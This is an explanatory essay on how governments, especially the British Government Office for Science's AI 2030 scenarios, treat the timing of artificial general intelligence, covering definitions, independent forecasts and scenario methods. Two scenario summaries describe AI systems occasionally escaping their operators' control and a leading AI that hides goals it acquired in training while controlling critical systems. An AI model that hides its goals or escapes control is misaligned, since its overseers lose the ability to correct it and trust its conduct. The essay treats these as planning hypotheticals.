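# How governments treat the timing of artificial general intelligence in strategic foresight

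## Official foresight documents and what they mean by an AGI timeline

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Governments have used it for decades to plan for energy, defence and ageing populations. In recent years they have also applied it to artificial intelligence, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and a few hold that it already has.

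An AI timeline is a belief about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It can be a single date, a range, or a probability for each year. Nearly every long-term official plan contains one, whether stated or not. For example, a ten-year plan for civil service hiring that leaves AI out assumes that AI won't change clerical work much in ten years. The assumption matters because of lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it working. If a new regulator takes four years to set up, a government that expects AGI in 2029 needs to make different decisions in 2026 than one that expects it in 2045.

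Some advisers would rather drop the question of when AGI will arrive. "Timelines and Policy Preparedness", a briefing paper published in May 2026 by the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that policymakers need to prepare for AGI rather than predict it, and that doubt about the date keeps delaying action. The argument has some merit, but anyone who prepares still has to decide when the preparations must work, and that deadline amounts to a timeline with no stated definition or source.

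### Kinds of document and the authority each carries

A statute has the most force because courts enforce it, and a date or threshold in it holds until the legislature changes it. A national strategy sets out what a government intends to do and often comes with funding, though the next government can drop it. A risk register lists hazards, usually rated for likelihood and impact, so that ministries and emergency services plan against the same list. An intelligence assessment gives analysts' judgement of what is happening or may happen, commonly in graded terms such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", and informs ministers without committing them. A leader's speech shows the direction the leader favours at the time.

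A scenario report has less formal authority than a statute or a strategy because it describes several futures and commits nobody to any of them. A detailed recent example is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June by the Government Office for Science, the British government's science advisers. It carries the line "This is not a statement of policy" near the top, so a scenario with recession-level unemployment is not evidence of what the Treasury expects. The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add one and see what changes.

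Such a document still has some weight. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, writes in the foreword that she wants the scenarios to serve as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to the workshops. Despite the disclaimer, an official who never looks at a forecast of AGI may still test a pensions or policing plan against the capability levels in this report.

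Other papers carry an official name but have even less official backing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) as a working paper, with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and may not match those of the bank or the Federal Reserve System, so its forecasts are not official Fed forecasts.

### Scenarios, forecasts and two kinds of horizon

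A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, with no claim that it is the likely one. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, so people can later score it. If AI progress has slowed by 2030, a forecaster who gave take-off a 90% chance will score badly. The Government Office for Science will not have been wrong to include a scenario in which AI took off, because it put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work.

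The office defends the choice by separating risk from deep uncertainty, which it says nobody can resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. That is too strong as a general claim, because forecasters do assign probabilities to AGI and update them as data come in, though those probabilities may not be any good. A department with one budget also has to weight the five scenarios somehow, and if the report gives no weights, readers will rely on their own hunches.

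In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap. The British key findings include a vague forecast that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. A scenario can also be scored like a forecast if it contains enough dates. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, wrote a dated scenario called AI 2027 and has since graded it against events. In August 2026, it estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

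The word "horizon" also causes confusion because it can mean either the predicted arrival date of AGI or a planning horizon, which is the last year a document considers, such as 2030 or 2040. A planning horizon doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, but it limits which arrival dates readers consider. A report that stops at 2030 is little help in thinking about AGI arriving in 2034.

A task horizon is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent evaluator, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours may take only minutes to do a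 task that takes a person 12 hours. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In early 2026, the best published value was about 12 hours at 50% success and about an hour and a half at 80%. The Government Office for Science uses the measure but warns that it captures progress in structured, checkable work such as programming, and does not cover messier cognitive work or the rate at which firms adopt AI.

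### Which AGI?

The British report contains two definitions of AGI. The one in its glossary requires human-level or higher performance across "most cognitive tasks". An annex on the evidence defines AGI as a system that can perform "any cognitive task that a human can", a definition it attributes to Morris et al.

The credit is off. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, set a lower bar. Their "Competent AGI", which they consider the best catch-all for many existing definitions, has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. That is close to the British glossary and well short of the British annex. (Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, is on the list of outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British report. The wording went through all the same.)

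The date given for AGI can shift by years depending on whether the definition requires AI to match people at "most" cognitive tasks or at "any" cognitive task, meaning all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI matches people at more than half of cognitive tasks by 2029, but doesn't match them at the last one, perhaps a months-long negotiation among people who know each other, until 2041. AGI would then arrive in 2029 under the first definition and in 2041 under the second, even if forecasters agreed completely about the technology. AI is likely to reach human level at different tasks in widely separated years. The Government Office for Science notes that gains in coding and mathematics may not carry over to tasks that are hard to check, such as designing experiments.

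Whether AGI arrives within the report's planning horizon depends on which definition is used. On the report's middle path, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which meets the glossary's definition. Only the fastest path, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes close to meeting the annex's definition.

The meaning of "human level" also depends on which humans an AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing leaves out people who can't write English. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and places an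 AI on the human distribution for each. A policy document could use "human level" for a system that scores above the median in all ten, matching at least half the sample, or for one at the 99th percentile in all ten, matching almost everyone. Nobody can run the full comparison yet. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient and find large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition.

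Other definitions are based on economic effect. METR's short briefing note *AGI* lists two: $100 billion in profits and a 10% growth rate in world output. When AGI arrives under these definitions depends on customers, regulators and managers as well as on the machine. Morris and colleagues argue for judging what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Familiar definitions are far apart on their scale of AGI levels. They place OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels above Competent AGI. They place Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI one level below Competent AGI.

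Company leaders rarely say which definition they have in mind. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice charity, names "unclear definition" as a weakness of their dates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in a 2024 interview that appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even about the year.

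"Transformative AI" usually means AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system counts as AGI. The term appears in the outlooks to 2040 that follow three of the five British scenarios, but the Government Office for Science never defines it. In one outlook, China might combine transformative AI with a lead over the United States. In another, transformative AI may arrive "within the decade", and in the third, society is already adapting to it. A reader can't tell whether the term means the same thing in all three. The annex cautions officials against fixating on AGI, partly because AI could have transformative effects well before anyone reaches it. That is sensible advice, but officials who follow it need to know what to watch for instead, which makes the missing definition a bigger problem.

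### Ways to handle the date

An official document can treat the timing of AGI in six ways, and many documents mix them.

- **Name a date:** one year by which the writers expect a stated capability.
- **Give a range:** an earliest and a latest year, with or without probabilities.
- **Fix a planning horizon and vary capability:** the year stays put, and each scenario assumes a different level of AI by then.
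- **Poll experts:** a median year from a survey, ideally with the spread of answers.
- **Set a target:** a year by which a government wants a capability or a level of use.
- **Say nothing:** the reader supplies a date, most often by assuming today's AI.

Targets are easy to misread, because a wish with a year attached looks just like a forecast.

### Today's independent forecasts

Judging whether an official assumption about AGI timing is early or late requires a comparison with other forecasts. Several groups outside government publish AGI forecasts, and their headline dates differ by more than twenty years. Much of the gap arises because they are forecasting different things.

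The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong record on near-term questions). Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The British office also has two versions. Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist.

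The median expert gave that an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050. People tend to quote the 2050 date without that condition. Including it gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) concerns an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group uses "AGI" to mean a later stage, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good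 as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians for that stage also moved about a year and a half earlier.

In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and a new main method, simple enough to check by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts this at 2 today, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and sets the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Growing the part above 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The estimate of today's uplift is the weak point. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believes is too low. Starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.2 moves it to spring 2029. The full model is more complex and has two other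 methods, based on revenue and on task horizons. The group is somewhat reassured that all three methods give similar dates.

The August post also clarifies that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. For a ministry planner, this puts them closer to the early end of the range than to a central estimate.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs two long-standing questions on general AI. The weaker one requires a single system that can pass a set of tests including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stricter one adds, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, a physical task that most definitions of AGI leave out. Forecasters there have generally expected the stricter milestone several years after the weaker one. Sentinel, a team that forecasts global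 catastrophes, asks about superintelligence, a system beyond AGI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | Panel majority agrees it exists before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 |
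| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Unclear at the time | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Unclear at the time | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Fastest technically feasible pace | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence | No slowdown, no catastrophe | Median 2039, range 2028 to 2050 |

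Definitions don't fully explain why Sentinel's median for superintelligence, a much harder milestone, is eleven years earlier than the expert panel's median for AGI. Some of the gap must come from the conditions, and some from disagreement about how fast AI is moving. The panel's experts expected the best task horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a value of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That is one measure of software work and doesn't show that 2050 is wrong, but it is slight evidence that the panel's dates are cautious.

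Forecasters also revise their AGI dates, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted the dates of named forecasters under one shared definition (most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans), though it acknowledged that the definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026, when every forecaster who updated chose an earlier date. Official documents change more slowly. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, by which time any AGI date it had taken from forecasters would have been two years old.

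## The British AI scenarios for 2030

Both editions of the British scenarios end in 2030, and neither predicts a year for AGI. They address timing through a judgement about how far AI could plausibly advance by then. The Government Office for Science first included that judgement in its framework in 2023 and revised it for the June 2026 edition.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The fullest account of the method is in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The office produced this first set of scenarios quickly to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and warned that it might therefore have missed some evidence. More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios and to a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The office consulted experts for the companion paper between April and September 2023,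 so the thinking behind the framework dates from ChatGPT's first year.

The work began with a list of 27 uncertainties about AI, from shortages of computing power to public sentiment. The office grouped them into five critical uncertainties, factors that are both influential and hard to predict: AI's capability, its ownership and accessibility, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics.

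The office then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of the five factors. For capability, the low outcome is AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, with a person overseeing it. The high outcome is "Initial AGI", which acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. The office admitted that limiting each factor to two outcomes was an unrealistic simplification, but did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

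Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To narrow them down, the office used morphological analysis, a technique for checking which values of several variables can coexist. It compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four factors, 40 pairs in all, and dropped the combinations that were especially implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to pick the final five.

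The experts voted for a diverse and interesting set of scenarios, not for the most likely ones. Two of the five chosen scenarios had the top score for capability, but that doesn't mean two-fifths of the experts expected AGI by 2030. The coherence check was also fairly loose, requiring little more than that the experts hadn't ruled a scenario out. They thought high capability fit best with weaker safety and a few big firms controlling access, but one chosen scenario combined the highest capability with the most open access, and another combined it with a safety score of 4 out of 5. Such odd combinations are still useful for testing plans.

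The office placed AGI at the top of its capability scale, treating AGI by 2030 as plausible, but only just. It classed anything beyond that as a "wildcard". One wildcard was superintelligence, in which an AI improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. The office judged this "possible, but not likely" by 2030, although its scenarios were officially not predictions.

### Six uncertainties and a relative scale

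For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the framework and rewrote the evidence and all the narratives. It now has six critical uncertainties, because peer reviewers' comments led it to separate job losses from adoption. (A firm can use AI everywhere and still employ the same number of people.) The six are:

- capability: how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or beats people
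- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries build the leading systems, and who can afford them
- security: whether AI stays under control, and how much harm malicious users do with it
- adoption: how widely people and firms use AI, and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement: whether AI mainly replaces workers or mainly helps them
- global cooperation: whether states agree on common standards or race each other

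The office describes the methodology as unchanged, but its account of the update includes no new elimination or vote. Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and six factors on a five-point scale give 15,625. The 2026 scenarios came from desk research, workshops and peer review, and most of their themes carry over from the earlier five. This is a reasonable way to update a set that departments already use, but it makes the choice of scenarios depend more on judgement than the 32-13-5 procedure suggests.

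Each factor has a score from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest outcome the office considers plausible for 2030 and 5 is the highest. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI systems "substantially more capable than those available today", and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. A security score of 5 allows for some malicious use, since nobody can prevent all of it.

Even the lowest level of AI capability in the five scenarios is quite high. Progress slows only after 2028 in both slow scenarios, so all five assume roughly two more years of rapid gains from the date of publication. None covers a stall in 2026 or 2027, so a finance ministry that wanted to estimate how one would affect tax revenue would have to write its own scenario.

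### What AI can do on each path by 2030

Each of the five scenarios assumes one of three paths for AI capabilities up to 2030: progress slows relative to current trends, continues in line with them, or accelerates sharply.

| | Slowed | Continued | Taken off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks | Outperforms people at a minority | Matches an average person at most | Outperforms experts at virtually all |
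| Length of work | Jobs in easily checked fields that take an expert days | Jobs that could take an experienced person a month or longer | Goals over any length of time |
| Learning after release | Basic | Stored knowledge and fairly regular automated retraining | Continuous |
| AI research | Faster, but not fully automated | Largely automated, with diminishing returns | Automated, with each advance speeding up the next |
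| Robots | Repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories | Some tasks around people, rarely outside industry | Complex tasks in changing surroundings, across many industries |
| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |

Even the slow path involves a lot of change, and officials who take "slowdown" to mean AI like that of 2026 will underestimate what they need to plan for. On this path, AI writes nearly all code, beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, and does well-defined jobs about as well as a competent human assistant. People are still better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships and sensitive judgements. On the middle path, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and people mainly set the direction.

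The middle and fast paths differ mostly in what happens when AI does AI research. On the middle path, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) do much of this research, but the gains shrink as computing power and good data run short. On the fast path, the same automation sets off "rapid recursive improvements". The Government Office for Science gives a reason to doubt the fast path in its annex on the evidence. AI probably has to become good at work whose results are hard to check, and have original ideas, before it can fully automate AI research. Otherwise, human decisions become the bottleneck in a laboratory that has automated everything else.

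The annex leaves open which of these will happen, and the scenarios omit intermediate cases. None has a capability score of 2 or 4, so none shows automated research moderately speeding up AI progress.

The annex describes the slow path as AI doing jobs that would take an experienced person days, while the Slow Burn narrative describes AI doing jobs "more quickly" than an experienced person would. Officials can compare task length with published task horizons to see which path the world is on. Speed doesn't help them much with this, because AI already works faster than people at many things.

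### Five futures, three levels of AI

The Government Office for Science gives a score beside each heading in the scenario narratives.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
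| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The web version's written descriptions of the charts sometimes differ from these scores. The description for Slow Burn puts security at about 5 and labour displacement just above 0, although the scale starts at 1. An annex on changes since the first edition gives that scenario a 2 for access, but the narrative gives it a 3. Anyone copying the numbers into a planning tool should use the scores in the headings.

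Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of AI but turn out very differently. In Slow Burn, progress slows because computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits and specialised data is scarce. Firms adopt AI at about the pace of electrification in the early 20th century. A market correction in 2028 temporarily holds back growth without causing a recession, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff.

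In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia disrupts chip supplies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with closed ones. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and AI spreads about as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s. States and criminals run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off many people.

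The middle path also has two contrasting scenarios. In Augmented Growth, laws, habits and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks. About half of businesses have adopted AI, unemployment is stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold most of the market and employers automate most jobs that people can do remotely. Only half the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, much of the profit goes abroad, and the fall in consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

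These pairs are the best feature of the set because they separate AI's capabilities from its effects on people. Open Frontier has weaker AI than Augmented Growth but more labour displacement. An official could therefore know exactly when AI would match an average worker and still not know whether to expect mass unemployment.

In the Take-Off scenario, a partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best AI systems, and allies get limited access several months late. Economic growth matches the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading AI has picked up goals during training that it hides from its operators, and it controls critical systems. Cooperation between states has the lowest possible score.

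Take-Off is the only scenario with very advanced AI by 2030, and nearly everything else goes wrong in it too. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell whether the cause was the speed of progress, the arms race or the AI's hidden goals. A second fast scenario, with AI that did what its operators wanted, would help separate these causes. The Government Office for Science argues in its annex that safety measures tend to lag behind capability and that powerful AI encourages arms races, which is a fair reason for making the dangerous version the main one. But it accepted an exception on the middle path, where Augmented Growth has the top score for both security and cooperation.

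(The health department kept only the three scenarios with more advanced AI when it adapted the set for its own planning.)

### "From 2029 onwards"

In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the change comes "from 2029 onwards". In the other three scenarios, the capabilities are in place "by 2030", which gives only a latest year. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI, so the difference may be only a matter of wording, but it matters to anyone who plans backwards from the date.

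In these two scenarios, AI could begin to do most remote work as early as January 2029, about two and a half years after the report came out. If a new regulator takes four years to set up and the government started on the day of publication, the regulator would open in June 2030, up to a year and a half after AI had begun doing this work. A reader who took the 2030 in the title as the deadline would overestimate the time available in both scenarios.

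In both scenarios, the "large and sudden shifts" in the workforce also begin in 2029, the year AI becomes able to do the work, and by 2030 employers have replaced large numbers of office workers. The change therefore takes two years at most. The Government Office for Science cites surveys showing that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the staff in those firms did. Most businesses could plausibly be using AI by 2030, since the share that do has more than doubled since late 2023. It is harder to believe that firms could reorganise around the technology, and shed staff on that scale, within two years of its arrival.

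The office is open about how much has to go right (or wrong) for this to happen. Its annex has a list of conditions for the scenarios with high adoption and displacement, which it calls "highly uncertain":

- Investment in computing speeds up worldwide, and both the total power of AI chips and the efficiency of training keep growing exponentially.
- Using AI for a job becomes much cheaper than employing a person.
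- Firms have strong reasons to adopt AI, and their staff change how they work.
- Britain keeps its access to foreign models.
- No regulation, redistribution of income or public backlash gets in the way.

The paper recommends more modelling to find the technical limits. If one of these conditions were not met, AI could still reach the stated capability in 2029, but the economic effects would come years later. The scenarios in effect contain two dates, one for the technology and one for its consequences, and there is less evidence for the second.

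The office gives no calculation to support the 2029 date either. It describes the more advanced scenarios as assumptions that draw on several sources and on expert judgement, and "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark". The format may also have influenced the date, because a scenario that ends in 2030 can show the consequences of advanced AI only if the AI arrives at least a little earlier.

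### What the office claims about AGI

None of the five narratives uses the term AGI, but three include AGI by 2030 under the glossary's looser definition. The office discusses the timing of AGI only in its annex on the evidence, where it does not rule out either an early or a late arrival.

AGI may come "significantly later than 2030" if it requires a major change in how people build AI. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's leading models, might have limits that larger models and more data can't overcome. AGI could also come before 2030 if developers can improve and scale up current techniques fast enough. The Government Office for Science gives three examples of how that might happen.

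One possibility is that models keep getting better as they use more computing power while working on an answer. Another is that developers find good reward signals for work that is hard to check. Developers train modern AI partly by trial and error, which requires a score for every attempt. Coding is easy to score because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but no quick test shows whether a research plan is good. The last possibility is that skills from easily checked work carry over to everything else without special training.

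Conditions like these are more useful to a government than a date alone, because officials can monitor whether they come true. Thresholds would make them more useful still, but the office doesn't specify how much carry-over from coding to other work would suggest that AGI will arrive early, or how long a lack of carry-over would have to last before officials should expect it to arrive late.

The annex also covers the data and computing power used for AI. Public text written by people may run out before 2030, though synthetic data and other sources might make up for it. The performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, and the office expects clusters up to 20 times as powerful as today's by 2028, "in line with this trend". At that rate, however, performance would grow only eightfold in the roughly 30 months from June 2026 to the end of 2028. A 20-fold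 increase would take about 43 months, so the office probably used 2025 hardware as its baseline.

The office gives the lack of an agreed definition as a second reason for policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold. In the same passage, it makes its own forecast that AI close to human level is likely to appear in some strategically important fields "within the next few years". Elsewhere in the annex, the office cites the Federal Reserve Board to claim that only American or Chinese laboratories have the resources to achieve AGI in the next five years. This suggests that the office considers AGI by 2031 a serious possibility, though it doesn't predict that AGI will arrive by then.

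The office also expects human-level capabilities, particularly in dangerous fields such as cyber attack, to come before robust solutions to alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its operators intend. For planning, this order may matter more than the year. If the office is right, governments will face human-level AI without reliable safeguards whether it arrives in 2029 or 2045. This expectation is hard to reconcile with Augmented Growth, where AI matches an average person and mostly does what its operators intend by 2030. A stress test can include an unlikely outcome, but the office's own evidence suggests that this one is unlikely.

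### Leaving out likelihoods and British policy

The office justifies giving no probabilities by citing deep uncertainty, and the choice also has practical advantages. Thirteen departments can use the same scenarios without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Ministers don't have to defend an official percentage for mass unemployment, and no department can cite a low probability as a reason to skip the Take-Off scenario.

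The five scenarios have no official probabilities, so a reader may treat them as equally likely. That gives a 40% chance of a slowdown, 40% of continued progress and 20% of take-off, but these figures come from how many scenarios the office wrote for each path, not from any estimate of likelihood.

Some of the wording also implies that certain scenarios are more or less likely. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. This counts against the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, though the office doesn't say so. Readers outside government may take such findings as official forecasts. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article on Global Government Forum, a news site for public servants, presents this finding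 as something "the government expects", although the office had filed the scenarios under "Research and analysis".

The scenarios leave out British government policy, which keeps them usable for testing new measures and means the Government Office for Science does not have to guess what ministers will do. The first edition calls this approach "policy off" and acknowledges that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. It also leaves out any largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts believed that good outcomes would need government action.

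As a result, the scenarios look worse than anyone should expect. In Transformation Economy, half of the workers AI replaces stay out of work, and the government brings in no new measures to help them. This scenario is a sensible starting point for designing such measures, but a poor forecast of 2030.

The rule also fails in Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the 2026 scenarios, in which allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so it must have taken part. The scenario also has AI transforming public services, which is hard to imagine without the government buying and approving it. An official who treats Augmented Growth as a future without British policy will overestimate how well things would go if the government did nothing.

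Leaving out British policy matters little for the timing of AGI, because Britain has limited influence over when American or Chinese companies reach a given level of capability, and the scenarios do include foreign governments' actions. The omission matters much more for jobs, taxes and public services, which depend heavily on British government decisions.

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for using the scenarios. In a stress test, a department checks how a policy performs in each scenario. In backcasting, it picks a future it wants for 2030 and works back to the steps that would lead there. In the third exercise, it introduces a shock, such as one company getting so far ahead that its rivals never catch up.

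In its guidance, the office also asks departments to work out how they would know which future they were heading for and what they would need to measure, but it doesn't suggest any indicators. This is a weakness, because a department can safely put off an expensive measure only if it will recognise the fast path in time to act. If thirteen departments each choose their own warning signs, they may also reach different conclusions about how fast AI is moving.

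### The outlook to 2040 and the stated limitations

Each narrative ends with a short "Outlook to 2040", the only part of the scenarios where an AGI that arrives in the 2030s could appear. But the office gives no scores for that period and warns that outcomes become much more uncertain over it.

The outlook for Slow Burn is the most relevant to timing. If progress slows by 2030, it may be because AI needs fundamentally new designs, which developers will keep looking for. A later breakthrough could have much larger effects. Institutions might have used the extra years to prepare, or they might not be ready. A government that saw progress stall in 2029 and closed its AI unit would risk being unprepared for such a breakthrough. The outlook also includes a future in which the obstacles to adoption persist and AI leaves a modest economic legacy, like that of information technology in the 1990s.

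After the Augmented Growth scenario, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. The office adds that the laws and habits that keep people involved in most work may not last, so the unemployment this scenario avoids in 2030 could still come later.

In the outlooks for Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the large-scale automation of physical work looks "increasingly likely to arrive by 2040". This is the closest the office gets to dating a capability beyond 2030. Transformation Economy could also turn into something like Take-Off if AI research became fully automated, because systems far better than human experts could then appear suddenly. A plan that a department has tested against Take-Off in 2029 may therefore be just as relevant to 2033.

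Many government decisions, such as those on pension rules, power stations and medical training, have effects that last well beyond 2030 and outlast even the period covered by the outlook. The outlook is also only a few paragraphs long and has no scores, which is too little to test those decisions against. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which would fall after the outlook's period.

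The Government Office for Science also lists the scenarios' limitations. Social effects such as loneliness, inequality and job quality have no scale of their own, and the office suggests that departments develop these themselves. Shortages of computing power, data and energy might hold back widespread use in many futures, including some where the narratives treat them as minor. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads to government intervention, which the scenarios leave out.

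The scenarios assume that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption, and this is the limitation most relevant to timing. The assumption is a reasonable default, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The office accepts that restricted access or legal, organisational and cultural barriers could limit adoption, and that AI would then displace fewer workers despite its abilities. But none of the five scenarios shows this happening with advanced AI, since adoption scores at least 4 wherever capability scores 3 or more. A department that thinks hospitals, courts and banks might barely use expert-level AI for years after 2029 would need to combine the fast capability path with an adoption score of 1 or 2, and write the rest of the scenario itself.

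## Checking the British scenarios against measured progress

The Government Office for Science has twice described the range of AI it considers plausible for 2030, in 2023 and in 2026. The differences between the editions show how quickly an official range can go out of date. METR's measurements of task horizons provide a rough check on the newer range.

### What changed between the editions

An annex to the 2026 edition pairs each new scenario with the old one it most resembles. The Government Office for Science changed all the names and several of the scores.

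| First edition | 2026 edition | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption down from 2 to 1, access up from 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new and more favourable scenario, takes its place |

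The Government Office for Science renamed its "AI Disappoints" scenario "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright. In the original scenario, AI had improved somewhat since the early 2020s, uptake was mixed, and investors were looking for the next big development. Slow Burn still has a market correction, but AI writes nearly all code.

By June 2026 the office was describing existing systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in certain fields. The first edition's low outcome for 2030 was AI that only responds to requests, so it was out of date with more than four years to go. This was a serious miss because the office had set out to describe extremes.

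The scores don't show this shift because each edition measures capability relative to the AI of its time. Open Frontier's score fell from 3 to 1 even though its AI is more capable than the "moderately capable" systems of AI Wild West. A department that put the old scores into a planning tool can't update them one at a time, because a 3 from 2023 represents a different level of capability than a 3 from 2026.

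The merger also removed the first edition's one combination of very advanced AI with fairly good safety, in AI on a Knife Edge.

The first edition of the British scenarios was already out of date when it was published in April 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimates 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. For o3, which OpenAI released in the same month as the scenarios, the figure is 121 minutes. The best models' horizon had grown about 35-fold while the scenarios were awaiting publication.

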